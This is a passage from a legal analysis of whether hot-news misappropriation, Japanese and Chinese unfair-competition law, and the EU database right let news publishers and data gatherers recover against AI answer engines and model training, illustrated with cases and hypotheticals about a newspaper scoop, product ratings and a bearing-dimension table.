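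Damages would let the rival publish at once and pay the newspaper afterwards. Neither leading case set an amount of damages for hot news, because AP's appeal concerned a preliminary injunction and the investment firms waived their claim to actual damages. The newspaper would have to prove how many readers and subscriptions it lost to one rival's story, which would be difficult if several outlets had repeated the news. Brandeis suggested that a legislature could avoid this problem by fixing the sum in advance. The copyright law of his time set damages between $250 and $5,000 for copying a newspaper's protected text.

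Holmes's order would have required INS only to credit AP, and INS could have skipped the credit by waiting to publish. Under his rule, a rival could report the lead tests immediately if it named the newspaper that had found them. Residents would get the news without delay, and the newspaper would gain some reputation but no money from the rival.

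## The hot-news claim applied to AI answers and AI training

The New York Times included a hot-news claim in its December 2023 suit against Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight local newspapers, led by the New York *Daily News*, did the same in April 2024. They argued that the companies had trained their models on the newspapers' work without permission, and that the models produced "informative text of the same general type and kind", which drew readers and advertisers away from the newspapers. Judge Stein, of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, dismissed these claims in April 2025, in the same opinion that rejected the Center for Investigative Reporting's claim over summaries.

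### What Judge Stein decided

To escape preemption, the newspapers had to allege at least time-sensitive facts, free-riding, and a threat to the existence of their product. Judge Stein found the first two missing, so he did not need to discuss the third.

Judge Stein began with free-riding and called non-attribution a "cornerstone" of it. Most of the newspapers' examples came from prompts that asked ChatGPT or Copilot for the text of an article by its title, and many of the prompts also named the newspaper. Most of the answers repeated the title. The newspapers could hardly show non-attribution when the person asking had typed in the source.

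In other examples, attached to the complaints as exhibits, each prompt quoted part of an article instead of giving its title, and ChatGPT supplied more of the text. Judge Stein reasoned that anyone who could quote the article had already seen it, so this was not hidden copying either. The newspapers also had not alleged that ChatGPT produced the text at the moment when they stood to profit from it, as the 1918 case requires.

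The Times made a separate claim for Wirecutter, its product-review site, which earns a commission when readers buy through its links. Judge Stein held that the reviews were not time-sensitive. The Times itself had described them as a growing catalogue covering thousands of products, and had discussed them separately from breaking news in its complaint. At the hearing, its lawyers pointed to recommendations for Black Friday and Christmas, but the complaint alleged that the AI answers harmed Wirecutter by leaving out the commission links, which costs it money at any time of year. The prompts had also asked for Wirecutter's picks and the answers had named Wirecutter, so the answers would have been worth little without the name.

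Judge Stein accepted that the companies might well be misappropriating Wirecutter's recommendations and profiting from research they had not paid for. But he held that this complaint belonged under copyright law and that the Copyright Act preempted the claims, so he dismissed them with prejudice.

His emphasis on attribution came from the 2011 decision about Fly, where the investment firm's name gave each recommendation its value. That reasoning applies better to Wirecutter than to news. His examples were also unusual because they came from people collecting evidence for a lawsuit. A resident worried about the water would not type in a headline.

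McCarthy, in *A Review of the NYT v. Microsoft AI-Copyright Ruling*, thinks the newspapers were perhaps unwise to sue where judges are most inclined to find that copyright preempts state claims over scraping (the automated copying of web pages).

### A fresh scoop without its source

None of the newspapers' examples showed a user asking an answer engine for that morning's news and getting a fresh scoop without any mention of the paper that broke it. The ruling does not decide such a case.

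In June 2024, *Forbes* reported that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was testing military drones in Silicon Valley. *Great Disappearance Acts* (Friedmann, 2026) recounts *Forbes*'s complaint that Perplexity repackaged the story the next day, sent it to subscribers as a phone notification, and turned it into an AI-generated podcast that ranked above *Forbes* in Google's results. Perplexity credited *Forbes* only through small buttons marked "F". Smaller publishers face the same problem. Nieman Reports' *A Potential Weapon Against Content Thievery* describes an AI podcast network that released an item about a Duke University pole vaulter minutes after the student newspaper published the story, apparently taking most of it from the newspaper.

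Suppose a resident asks an answer engine for the morning's local news four minutes after the newspaper publishes its story. The engine replies that the city hid 212 failed lead tests and names no source. The newspaper can use its payroll to prove the cost of gathering that fact. It can also show that the fact was time-sensitive, because the story is worth most while nobody else has it.

Free-riding is harder to prove than it looks, because the engine's operator would point to its own spending. CNN's complaint quotes Perplexity as saying that its crawling and indexing systems use tens of thousands of processors, and in Fly's case the appeals court counted the work of collecting recommendations in Fly's favour. But INS also paid people to read, rewrite and telegraph AP's stories, and still lost. The engine, likewise, can find the count of 212 only after somebody else has paid to establish it.

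The operator could also argue that it does not pose as the gatherer of the news, since users know that an answer engine searches the web and has no reporters. Judge Stein's approach favors the newspaper more, because he asked whether the answers lacked attribution, not what users believed. A judge could reasonably rule for either side.

Whether an AI product competes directly with a news publisher depends largely on the product. CNN alleges that Perplexity sends users unprompted emails promoting its ability to gather news, and that it adapted its own models for tasks that include browsing news. Such conduct would be good evidence that a news-focused engine competes directly with publishers. The operator of a general assistant, which people use mostly for drafting letters or fixing code, could argue that it is in a different business, although it competes with a newspaper when it answers a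 question about the news.

The threat to the newspaper's existence or quality would probably decide the case. Losing one scoop would not close a newspaper, so it would need figures on lost visits across many stories and evidence that it had cut reporting as a result. It would also have to separate the effect of AI from everything else that has hurt the press. In *Seattle Times v. OpenAI* (2026), a complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft, The Seattle Times and Newsday concede on the first page that "numerous societal and economic forces" had already weakened independent journalism, a concession any defendant would quote.

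The newspaper would also have to collect its evidence quickly. Only the operator can see what users received, so the newspaper's staff would have to ask the engine ordinary questions within minutes of publishing and record the time of each answer. Publishers have struggled to collect examples even for copyright claims, which have no such deadline. Perplexity says the Times and the *Chicago Tribune* produced just 11 similar outputs in suits asserting 3,240 works, according to Bloomberg Government's *CNN Files Latest News Copyright Suit Against Perplexity AI*.

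### Four words that defeat most of the claim

The engine's operator can avoid most of this by adding "according to the newspaper" to its answers, which takes almost no effort. Under the Fly decision, as Judge Stein read it, an answer that credits its source is not free-riding, and the claim requires free-riding. The resident sees the newspaper's name but already knows the finding, and so has little reason to visit its site. The claim therefore encourages operators to give credit, much as Holmes proposed in 1918, but gets the newspaper no payment.

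A newspaper could still argue that the four-word credit does not defeat its claim. Pitney's majority would have ruled against INS even if it had named AP, and a state court outside New York might prefer his view. The newspaper could also argue that the credit is too unclear or too hard to see. Friedmann calls it "semi-plagiarism" when an engine lists its sources at the end of an answer, so that readers can't tell which source supports which statement, or shrinks them to tiny numbered buttons. He argues from the 1918 case that this misrepresents where the news came from. He wrongly says that Holmes found no deception. Deception was the only wrong Holmes saw, so his actual opinion supports Friedmann's argument better than Friedmann's account of it does. Judge Stein did not consider how visible a credit must be, but he was satisfied with answers that repeated an article's title, which suggests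 that he would not require much.

The engine might also credit the wrong publication. Suppose another site rewrites the lead-test story at 9:02 without naming the newspaper, and the engine finds that version first. The engine would cite the page it used, but that page's publisher copied the story. The newspaper would then have a better claim against that site than against the engine, because the site is in roughly the same position as All Headline News, which AP sued in 2008.

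### Training, and the ratings

A model trained a year after the story can state that the city hid 212 failed tests, usually without crediting anyone. A plaintiff could therefore easily show the non-attribution that Judge Stein found missing, but the news would no longer be hot. As Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann put it in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), "Hot news is ice cold six months later." Even a model released a month after the story would arrive weeks after other papers had repeated it. A hot-news claim against training therefore fails on timing. Retrieval is fast enough to support a claim, but an AI company can avoid one by citing the source.

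The same three scholars doubt that the claim would work against real-time systems either. Search engines and news aggregators already give quick access to other people's reporting, often without paying and with less credit than publishers want. If the hot-news claim does not solve that problem, the scholars think it is unlikely to solve it for AI. This seems too pessimistic about the law. A search engine that shows a headline and a link sends some of its readers to the newspaper, whereas Perplexity used to advertise that its users could "skip the links". The courts also have not clearly established that aggregators are safe from the claim, since AP and All Headline News settled and Fly won partly because it named its sources. The comparison is more convincing as a prediction about publishers, who rarely used the claim against aggregators and may not use it against answer engines.

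Like Wirecutter's, the magazine's ratings are not time-sensitive, because they serve a shopper as well in March as in November. The magazine still has a small chance with the Black Friday argument, because Judge Stein rejected it based on what the complaint alleged. If the magazine rushed out its ranking while wildfire smoke covered a region, and most buyers chose a purifier that week, it could claim that an answer engine took its sales just when it expected to earn them. It would still have to show that the engine left out its name. The firm can't make this argument for its table, because a bearing's diameter will be the same next year.

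### Why newer suits leave the claim out

American publishers still accuse AI companies of free-riding but have mostly dropped the hot-news misappropriation claim. CNN wrote in its 2026 complaint that Perplexity "is free riding on CNN reporting" and warned that less revenue would mean less journalism. That is almost exactly the economic argument for hot news, but CNN did not sue for misappropriation. The Times also accuses Perplexity of free-riding, Bloomberg Government reports, but sued it for copyright and trademark infringement, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Times Sues Perplexity AI in Latest IP Case* (2025). The Seattle Times and Newsday also sued under copyright and trademark law in September 2026. They object that AI products give readers "the same information Plaintiffs' journalism was created to deliver", but they use this to argue against fair use.

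Judge Stein's ruling is an obvious reason for caution, since all of these suits are in his court, and the trademark claims may be another. CNN and the Times complain that Perplexity puts their names on text they never wrote, and a hot-news claim would add to the same suit the complaint that it leaves their names off. Both complaints can be true of different answers, but they are in tension. Perplexity is defending the tags that identify its sources against the trademark claims, according to Mealey's *Perplexity Says ‘Answers Engine’ Doesn’t Trample Trademark, Copyrights* (2026), and the same tags would be its best defence to a hot-news claim.

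Nieman Reports proposes that a news organisation revive the claim by suing for unfair competition that exploits reporters' labour, and leave copyright out of the suit. Tori Ekstrand, a University of North Carolina professor who has studied the doctrine, told the magazine that it "was always about protecting labor". The magazine also reads Judge Stein as leaving room for suits against companies that turn scraped reporting into competing AI content. Such a suit could in principle pass the test he applied, but he did not mention that kind of business.

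Renaming the claim would not avoid preemption, which depends on what a claim forbids. The newspaper would still have to prove timing, free-riding and the threat to its reporting. The proposal works best against the podcast network, which only copied, did so within minutes, and competed for the same local audience. But such a defendant may have little money to pay damages and could start crediting its sources at any time.

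### Japan: a small award and a large limit

Japanese law allowed for a claim independent of the hot-news doctrine. Under Article 709 of Japan's Civil Code, anyone who wrongfully infringes another's legally protected interest must pay for the damage, whether or not that interest is a copyright.

The *Yomiuri Shimbun*, a national newspaper, used this rule against Digital Alliance, a company whose software scrolled news headlines across other people's websites. Many of the headlines were Yomiuri's, copied word for word or nearly so. In October 2005 the Intellectual Property High Court in Tokyo held that the headlines were too short and ordinary for copyright, but still found Digital Alliance liable. Yomiuri had spent labour and money to produce headlines that it could sell on their own, and Digital Alliance had copied them repeatedly, for profit and while they were fresh. Yomiuri did not have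 to prove any threat to its existence. The court refused its request for an injunction and awarded damages of about ¥240,000, or roughly $2,000.

An earlier ruling, from the Tokyo District Court in 2001, would interest the firm more. A software company had built a database of car specifications and kept it up to date at great expense. The database was not creative enough for copyright, but the court held a competitor liable under the Civil Code for copying a large part of it into its own product. Timing did not matter on those facts, and bearing dimensions are much the same sort of data.

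Japan's Supreme Court then narrowed this route in December 2011. Television stations had broadcast excerpts from North Korean films, which Japanese copyright law did not protect because Japan does not recognise North Korea. A lower court had awarded damages under the Civil Code. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that using a work outside copyright is not wrongful unless it harms an interest other than the exclusive use that copyright law governs. This rule has much the same effect as preemption in the United States. A newspaper would have to explain how its interest in fresh facts differs from that exclusive use, and claimants have seldom succeeded with a similar argument since.

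In August 2025 the Yomiuri sued Perplexity in Tokyo. Two other Japanese newspaper publishers, Nikkei and Asahi, filed their own suit later that month, which Nolan (2025) covers in *Perplexity, the $18 billion AI ‘answer machine,’ wants to play nice*. All three rely mainly on copyright. Nikkei and Asahi also allege unfair competition, but over answers that attached their names to false information, so their claim is closer to CNN's trademark counts than to the 2005 Digital Alliance case. An AI answer that restates a finding in new words would also be harder to sue over than the headlines Digital Alliance copied. Japan's competition regulator may be more useful to the newspapers. It is studying how AI search services use news, according to a white paper by the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE).

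In Japan, the firm could also turn to the unfair competition statute, which since 2019 has protected large collections of data that a business supplies only to selected customers under electronic controls such as passwords. Improperly taking or using such data is unlawful even if the data can't be copyrighted. But the statute doesn't protect data identical to what the public can get free, and a developer would argue that this excludes the firm's table because each dimension appears on a manufacturer's own sheet.

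### China: business ethics and substitution

Article 2, the general clause of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, requires businesses to act in good faith and observe business ethics. In 2010, in a dispute over kelp exports, the Supreme People's Court set three conditions for applying it. The conduct must not already be covered by a specific rule, must actually have harmed a competitor's lawful interests, and must be improper by recognised standards of business ethics.

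Dianping, a restaurant review site, sued the search company Baidu under this clause. Baidu's map and question-and-answer services displayed many of Dianping's reviews in full, with the source named and linked. Baidu had also obeyed Dianping's instructions to crawlers. Dianping won anyway, in 2016 and again on appeal in 2017, with 3 million yuan in damages. The Shanghai Intellectual Property Court accepted that Baidu's map was a useful service and that information on the web is not Dianping's property. But it found that Baidu had taken more than it needed, and that people who could read the full reviews on the map had no reason to visit Dianping.

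The Shanghai court's reasoning fits answer engines closely. Crediting Dianping did not help Baidu, because the court looked at whether Baidu's service replaced Dianping's. The evidence that Judge Stein found decisive in New York would therefore matter far less in Shanghai. Dianping also did not have to show that its reviews were fresh or that it might have to close. However, Baidu copied whole reviews, which is much more than repeating one finding from an article.

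A 2018 case in Shenzhen involved data closer to bare facts. One company ran an app that showed where the city's buses were, using data from devices on the vehicles. A rival's crawler broke the app's encryption and took the data for a competing app. The court treated the live positions as commercially valuable to the company that collected them and awarded 500,000 yuan. The encryption was important, and the statute now addresses such conduct directly. An amendment in force since October 2025 forbids using fraud, coercion, circumvention of technical protections or similar improper means to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds, where this harms the business and disrupts competition.

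Chinese courts have had fewer chances to apply these rules to chatbots. *China GenAI Litigation Update* (Ran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) surveys generative AI cases that are mostly about copyright. Under the data cases, the newspaper's chances would depend on how the engine got the story. If the engine evaded a paywall four minutes after publication, the newspaper could cite the bus case and the new provision, whether or not the answer named the newspaper. If the story was open to everyone, the newspaper would have to argue that repeating the finding breached business ethics, which is much harder when people may discuss the news freely.

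The firm would have a stronger claim than it has in New York. A developer that broke into its subscriber site and copied all 60,000 dimensions would have taken the whole product by improper means, and the firm would not need to show that any of the numbers was new. If an AI system answered a mechanic's question about a single bearing from a manufacturer's public sheet, the firm would have no claim in either country.

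## The European database right

The European Union's *Directive 96/9/EC* (1996) gives the maker of a database a right based on the investment made in building it. Lawyers call this the sui generis right (Latin for "of its own kind"). A firm can use it to sue over a copied table of bearing dimensions without showing that the figures are recent, that it arranged them creatively or that the copier bypassed a password. The right covers the collection and leaves each fact in it free, which is close to what Robert Denicola wanted from American law in 1981. Sganga (2023) describes the right as a worldwide novelty and the most disputed part of a much-criticised law.

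### What a maker must prove and what it can forbid

The directive defines a database as a collection of independent works, data or other materials, arranged systematically or methodically, that users can look up one at a time. Materials are independent if they keep their value when separated from one another. The firm's table qualifies because a bearing's diameter means the same thing without the other rows. A chapter cut into single sentences would not qualify, because the sentences depend on one another for their meaning.

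The maker must also have invested substantial money, time or effort in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. The directive sets no minimum, but $400,000 a year spent on collecting and checking should be enough in any member state.

A maker who meets this test can forbid extraction and re-utilisation of all or a substantial part of the database's contents. Extraction means transferring the contents to another medium, even temporarily, and re-utilisation means making them available to the public. Lawful users of a database that is open to the public may take insubstantial parts for any purpose, and a contract cannot remove this right. However, nobody may take insubstantial parts repeatedly and systematically if this conflicts with the normal exploitation of the database or unreasonably harms the maker's interests.

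The right lasts 15 years, counted from the start of the year after the maker finishes the database or first publishes it. A substantial new investment starts a new term for the database that results from it, so the firm's yearly spending could renew its right indefinitely. It is unclear whether a new term also covers old rows that nobody has rechecked. An English court asked the EU's judges that question in the horseracing case described below, but they did not need to answer it.

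The right protects only makers based in the EU, unless the EU extends it to another country by agreement. A company that has only a registered office there must also have a genuine, continuing link with a member state's economy. A firm in Ohio would have no claim under this right even if a French company copied its whole table in Paris. The rest of this section therefore assumes that the firm is Dutch and that the newspaper and magazine are also based in the EU.

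The database right gives the gatherer control, which it can sell. It gives the gatherer almost no claim to credit, although countries that allow extraction for teaching or research must require users to name the source. The European Commission's first draft, in 1992, would have forced the owner of a database that was the only source of its contents to license them on fair terms, but the final text left this out.

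### Creating data and collecting it

The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, narrowed the right in November 2004 in four rulings on sports data, which it outlined in a press release, *Judgment of the Court* (2004). The best known is *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill*. The Board ran British racing and kept a database of races and thoroughbred horses. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the database cost about £4 million a year and occupied about 80 employees. William Hill, a bookmaker, showed some of the race information on its betting site, having taken it from newspapers and from a subscription service that the Board supplied.

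The court held that investment in obtaining data means the cost of finding and collecting existing materials, not the cost of creating the data. The Board had spent its money deciding when and where races would take place and which horses would run, and its checks on owners and jockeys were part of drawing up the list of runners. William Hill had therefore not taken a substantial part of the database, however important the runners' names were to its business. Football leagues lost for the same reason. They created their own fixture lists, about 2,000 matches a season, and had no separate cost of collecting the data.

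The court's distinction denies the right to organisations such as football leagues, which have little need for it and could do a lot of harm with it. Like Rural with its telephone directory, a league would produce its data anyway, because it cannot run a season without fixtures. It is also the only possible source of the data, so a right over its fixture list would let it decide who could run a football pool.

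The distinction between creating data and collecting it helps the firm. A manufacturer that decides a bearing will be 25 millimetres wide creates that figure. The firm finds it on the manufacturer's sheet, checks it and corrects a misprint. The firm can therefore have a right over the 60,000 dimensions it collected, while the manufacturers would struggle to claim one over their own. In June 2026, a Norwegian appeals court applied the same distinction to a supplier's product list, under a statute that implements the directive. According to the law firm Schjødt, only the work of collecting, checking or presenting the contents counted.

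Under the 2004 rulings, a maker also keeps the right after publishing a database or licensing somebody else to distribute it. A copier who takes a substantial part from a licensee's website still needs the maker's permission.

### Search tools that replace the database

The next two cases were about search engines and matter most for AI. In *Innoweb v Wegener*, the Dutch company Wegener ran AutoTrack, a site with 190,000 to 200,000 advertisements for used cars, 40,000 of which appeared nowhere else (Virtanen 2014). Innoweb's site, GasPedaal, let people search AutoTrack and other car sites with a single query. Pinsent Masons notes that each search displayed only "a very small part" of AutoTrack's contents, and Innoweb argued that it had not taken a substantial part.

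In December 2013 the EU Court of Justice ruled against Innoweb because its tool gave the public access to the entire database. IPPT's *Re-utilisation of whole or substantial part of database by dedicated meta engine* (2014) quotes the three features the court relied on. The tool had a search form with essentially the same functions as the database's own. It passed users' queries to the database in real time. It merged duplicate results and presented them in its own format, ordered by criteria similar to the database's.

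In *CV-Online Latvia v Melons* (2021), the CJEU considered a search engine run by Melons, which regularly copied CV-Online's Latvian job site and others onto its own servers. Jobseekers could search the copies and follow links to the original advertisements. The court found that Melons was both extracting and re-utilising CV-Online's database, although it never sent live queries to CV-Online.

But they added that a maker can prohibit such acts only if the acts put its investment at risk, meaning that the maker might not recover the cost through the normal operation of the database. They observed that sites like Melons's help people find information and compare offers, and that the law must balance this benefit against the maker's interest. They left the Latvian court to decide whether CV-Online's investment was at risk. In Wolters Kluwer's *Access to information and competition concerns*,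 the legal scholars Martin Husovec and Estelle Derclaye describe the ruling as redefining the right.

This test resembles the last element of the American hot-news claim, which requires that free-riding threaten the gatherer's product. The European version is easier to meet because the maker need only show a risk of not recovering its costs. It is also more open to argument than the directive's basic prohibition, which does not mention risk.

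### Mining exceptions, connected machines and the UK

The EU's text and data mining exceptions apply to both copyright and the database right. Under Article 4 of the 2019 directive, a developer may therefore extract an entire database for analysis unless the maker has opted out. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Advocate General Szpunar (2026) advised the CJEU in November that using Article 4 for AI training neither conflicts with the normal exploitation of works nor unreasonably harms their owners. His opinion does not bind the judges, and he considered the question hypothetical in that case because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles.

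In October 2025, a Danish court ruled for BoligPortal, a rental site, in its database claim against ReData, which sells property data. ReData had collected eight data points about each home, including rent, location and number of rooms, although BoligPortal's privacy policy prohibited scraping. BoligPortal planted 12 advertisements with invented details, much as Rural had invented telephone subscribers, and the details soon appeared on ReData's platform. According to BDK Advokati's *BoligPortal v. ReData*, the court found that BoligPortal had invested substantially in checking landlords' entries against public registers and by telephone. It also accepted the privacy policy as a valid opt-out because software could read the page.

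The Danish Eastern High Court lifted the injunction on 12 May 2026. It held that software must be able to interpret an opt-out well enough to stop copying, and that the privacy policy did not meet this standard, according to Hogan Lovells' *BoligPortal A/S v. ReData A/S*. A further appeal was pending when the firm wrote its summary. BoligPortal had argued that the usual alternative, a robots.txt file listing the crawlers a site turns away, works only if the owner knows the crawler's name. It had not known that ReData was scraping its site. The objection seems fair for small gatherers, who cannot track every scraper.

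Article 4 permits extraction but not re-utilisation. A developer may copy the firm's table to analyse it, but the exception does not cover publishing the table or building a service that lets the public search it.

Since September 2025, Article 43 of the EU's Data Act has also excluded from the database right any data that a connected product, or a digital service tied to it, obtains or generates. The Act entitles people who use cars, tractors or smart appliances to get the resulting data and pass it on, and manufacturers might otherwise have used the database right to refuse. The exclusion does not affect the firm's table, because its figures come from sheets, but the firm would have no database right over wear readings it collected from sensors inside bearings.

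The United Kingdom has its own version of the right, set out in 1997 regulations that closely follow the EU directive. Databases completed before 2021 generally keep their rights in both places until their terms run out. For newer databases, a British maker has only the British right and an EU maker only the EU right. Britain never adopted the 2019 directive, so it has no exception for commercial data mining, and a British maker can object to scraping in Britain without having opted out. British courts also don't have to follow the CV-Online ruling, because it came five months after Brexit took full effect.

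### Three ways to take the table

Suppose an AI developer buys a subscription to the Dutch firm's table, downloads all 60,000 rows and trains a model on them. This is extraction of the whole database, which Article 4 permits unless the firm has opted out. The firm can easily opt out, because the 2019 directive's preamble accepts a contract term as an opt-out for material that is not publicly available online, and the firm's customers all sign a contract.

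Even with a valid opt-out, the firm must show a risk to its investment. A model trained on each dimension only once or twice will probably get most of them wrong, so few mechanics would cancel their subscriptions because of it. The firm's better argument is that it could have sold the developer a training licence, which would have helped cover its costs. The developer would reply that licensing for training is not part of the table's normal operation, an argument that is strongest if the firm has never sold such a licence.

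The developer may also have copied the table in the United States, where the EU right does not apply. The firm could still object to answers sent to European users. In a 2012 case over live football data, the EU Court of Justice held that re-utilisation takes place at least in the country whose public the sender targets. But the firm would have to show that the model's answers made a substantial part of the table available, not just a few correct diameters.

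An answer engine that fetches one row when a mechanic asks about one bearing takes a sixty-thousandth of the table, and that row cost the firm less than $7 to obtain and check. Taken alone, that is plainly insubstantial. But Innoweb's searches were small too, and the judges looked at what its tool let the public reach. If the answer engine sends each mechanic's question to the firm's own search page as it arrives, it works much like Innoweb's tool, because the chat box replaces the firm's search form and the mechanic has no reason to visit the site. If the engine only finds one of the firm's pages now and then through a general web search, it doesn't open up the whole table in the same way.

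The stored index matters more after the CV-Online judgment. An engine that keeps a copy of the table and answers from it has extracted the whole database, even if each user receives only one number. The firm would still have to prove the risk to its investment, but it would have better evidence than CV-Online had, because Melons sent jobseekers on to CV-Online's site, whereas a mechanic who has the diameter needs nothing more from the firm. Records showing that former subscribers now ask an AI system instead would probably satisfy a court.

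An engine that fetches 20,000 rows a month is easiest to stop if it rarely fetches the same row twice. In a month it would then take a third of the table, representing about $133,000 of the firm's annual spending, and in three months it could take the whole table. A court might call a third substantial on its own. If not, the rule on repeated small takings would apply, because in the horseracing case the court asked whether such acts could together rebuild a substantial part of the database, and found that William Hill's could not.

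The answer changes if mechanics keep asking about the same 500 common bearings. The engine could then make 20,000 fetches a month and never obtain 1% of the table. The firm could not rely on customer demand for those 500 rows, because the court measures the quality of a part by the investment in it, not by its value to users. The firm would need to show that the common sizes were unusually expensive to check. It should therefore log which rows the engine requests as well as how many.

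In each of these cases, an AI company can avoid infringing the right by reading the manufacturers' sheets itself, because the firm does not own the dimensions and has a claim only against people who take its collection. In *Feist*, the U.S. Supreme Court wanted to spare competitors this result because it makes someone repeat work already done.

### The scoop and the ratings

The newspaper's story about the lead tests is not a database, because its sentences depend on one another and the directive's preamble excludes a literary work as such. The newspaper's website, with thousands of separate articles that readers can search, probably is one. An answer engine that copies the entire site into an index therefore risks a database claim as well as a copyright claim. But the finding that the city hid 212 failed tests is a tiny part of the site, so an engine that states it in one line has not taken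 a substantial part of the database.

The newspaper would have a better claim if it published a searchable list of the 212 tests with each address, date and lead level. The results already existed in the city's records, so the newspaper spent most of the seven months and $150,000 obtaining and verifying them. An engine that reproduced the list, or let residents search it by address, would probably need permission. Anyone could still report the count and discuss the scandal, but the right would restrict access to the results a resident needs to learn whether the pipes on her own street failed.

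The magazine must first show that it obtained its test results and did not create them. The results could be seen as created, because a noise reading for an air purifier does not exist until someone takes it. The English Court of Appeal faced a similar problem in 2013, in a case about a service that sent people to football matches to record goals and other events as they happened. Sir Robin Jacob reasoned that a scientist who takes a measurement records a fact that was already there, and the court upheld the database right. Germany's highest civil court took a similar view in 2010 in a case about records of lorries using toll motorways. On that reasoning, the magazine obtained its readings, which would give it a claim over measurements that American copyright does not protect.

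The magazine's overall scores fit the database right less well than its measurements do. The magazine decides how much quietness should count, so a score looks more like a fixture list, which a league creates, than a goal, which someone observes and records. American copyright therefore protects the judgments in the ratings, while the European right protects the investment in the measurements.

The Data Act could complicate even the magazine's claim to its measurements. If the magazine uses a networked particle counter, a developer might argue that the readings come from a connected product and so fall outside the database right. A court might well reject this argument, because the exclusion is aimed at manufacturers that withhold data from their customers, but the wording could support it.

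An AI system that reports every machine's noise level has probably taken a substantial part of the magazine's very small database. If the system only names the winner, it has taken none of the readings, so the magazine again has no claim, even though that answer loses it a sale.

### Suits that plead the right

Few database makers have used the database right against AI companies, and none has yet won a lasting ruling. Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London in January 2023. According to DLA Piper (2025), Getty sought a declaration that Stability had infringed its database rights, copyright and trademarks. Getty dropped its claim over training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI & Copyright Case Tracker*. It also dropped its claim over outputs. The database claim depended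 on the same acts, so it ended too, and the judgment of November 2025 did not test the right.

Mumsnet, a British parenting forum with more than six billion words of members' posts, complained in 2024 that OpenAI had scraped the site. TechRadar's *Mumsnet is launching a legal complaint against OpenAI for scraping its content* lists claims for copyright infringement, breach of the site's terms and infringement of its database right, and a demand that OpenAI delete the data. The Lawyer's *Harbottles backs Mumsnet in OpenAI clash* described this as a pre-action dispute, the stage before a formal suit. Taylor Wessing's tracker, which runs to mid-2026 but is not presented as complete, has no entry for the dispute.

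The database right suits Mumsnet better than copyright, because Mumsnet's members wrote the posts and normally own the copyright in them. Mumsnet would have to show what it spent on collecting, checking or presenting the posts. The first Danish ruling in BoligPortal's case is encouraging for Mumsnet, because landlords had typed in the listings themselves and the court still counted the site's spending on verification and on its platform. But removing abusive posts, as a moderator does, is not quite the same as checking facts.

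Dutch news publishers also relied on the database right, along with copyright and the press publishers' right, in a case against HowardsHome, a company that used AI to summarise their articles. An Amsterdam court ruled against them in 2024, finding that legal exceptions, including the mining exception, justified the use and that a robots.txt file blocking only certain AI crawlers was not a valid opt-out. As in Denmark, the publishers lost because of the form of their opt-out, not because of how much they had invested.

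### Did the right produce more databases?

EU lawmakers created the database right to encourage investment in databases. The directive's preamble, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Directive 1996/9*, refers to "a very great imbalance" in database investment between Europe and the largest database-producing countries. Lawmakers predicted that investment in modern systems would not take place in Europe without stable and uniform legal protection.

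The European Commission tested the prediction in December 2005 by counting entries in the Gale Directory of Databases, a commercial catalogue. The directory had 3,092 entries for databases from EU countries in 1998, 4,085 in 2001 and 3,095 in 2004. Production rose by about a third after member states put the right into force, then fell back to its 1998 level. Europe produced roughly one database for every two American ones in 1996 and one for every three in 2004, although the United States had no such right. The Commission concluded that the right's effect on production was unproven. European publishers told the Commission that the right was essential to their business. The Commission listed repeal among its options but left the law unchanged.

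These counts are crude because they give a vast legal archive the same weight as a small catalogue, and the collapse of internet companies after 2000 probably explains some of the fall. But they cover the period when the right was strongest, before the court narrowed it in November 2004. If the right had a large effect on investment, it should have shown up in the counts from those years.

In its second evaluation, in April 2018, the Commission again found no proven effect of the database right on database production or on the competitiveness of the European industry. It saw some benefit in having one set of rules across member states, noted that the right did not broadly cover machine-generated data, and did not recommend repeal or major reform.

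A firm like the Dutch one may still depend on the right in a particular dispute, and neither evaluation rules that out. But the economic case for the right was that it would lead to new databases, and both official evaluations tried and failed to find databases that it had produced. The evaluations also predate answer engines, so they cannot show whether those who gather data will need the right more when customers no longer visit their databases.

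### Why the American bills failed

Congress considered a similar law several times between 1996 and 2004. American publishers wanted one partly because the EU directive did not give them the right in Europe, and its preamble made any extension to them depend on comparable protection in the United States. The first bill, in May 1996, would have created a property right lasting 25 years. It died in committee, and that December a diplomatic conference in Geneva dropped a proposed database treaty.

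Representative Howard Coble of North Carolina then recast the idea as a rule against misappropriation, meaning the taking of a substantial part of a collection in a way that causes commercial harm. The House passed his bill in May 1998 and later attached it to what became the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, but negotiators from the two chambers removed it. Scientists, universities and libraries feared that researchers would have to pay for data they had always shared. The Justice Department warned of constitutional problems. *Feist* had held that Congress cannot use the copyright clause to reward effort alone, and opponents doubted that it could do so through its power over commerce.

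In 1999 two House committees produced rival bills, one broad and one aimed mainly at competitors who resold copied databases, and neither reached a vote of the full House. Large publishers, estate agents and eBay wanted protection, while telephone companies and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed it. The American database industry was also growing without such a law, which made it hard to argue that the industry needed one.

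Coble tried again in October 2003 with a much narrower bill. It borrowed the main elements of Judge Winter's hot-news test, so the plaintiff would have had to show time-sensitive copying and a threat to the existence or quality of its product. The House Judiciary Committee approved it in January 2004. Two months later, the Energy and Commerce Committee urged the House to reject it and backed a weaker alternative that the Federal Trade Commission would have enforced. Neither bill came to a floor vote. An American firm selling bearing dimensions would have gained little from Coble's bill, because those figures don't go out of date.

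## Payment by statute, by bargaining rules and by contract

A legislature can direct money to newspapers, and a newspaper can charge for access to its website, even if no one owns the facts it reports. Since 2019, several governments have passed payment laws, mostly aimed at Google and Meta. Some of those laws now apply to AI companies, which also face publishers' own terms of use, access restrictions and fees.

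### The press publishers' right

Article 15 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) lets news publishers authorise or forbid online services to copy their publications or make them available to the public. This press publishers' right is separate from the copyright in each article. According to the preamble, publishers had trouble licensing their work to news aggregators and media monitoring services, which made it harder to recover their investment.

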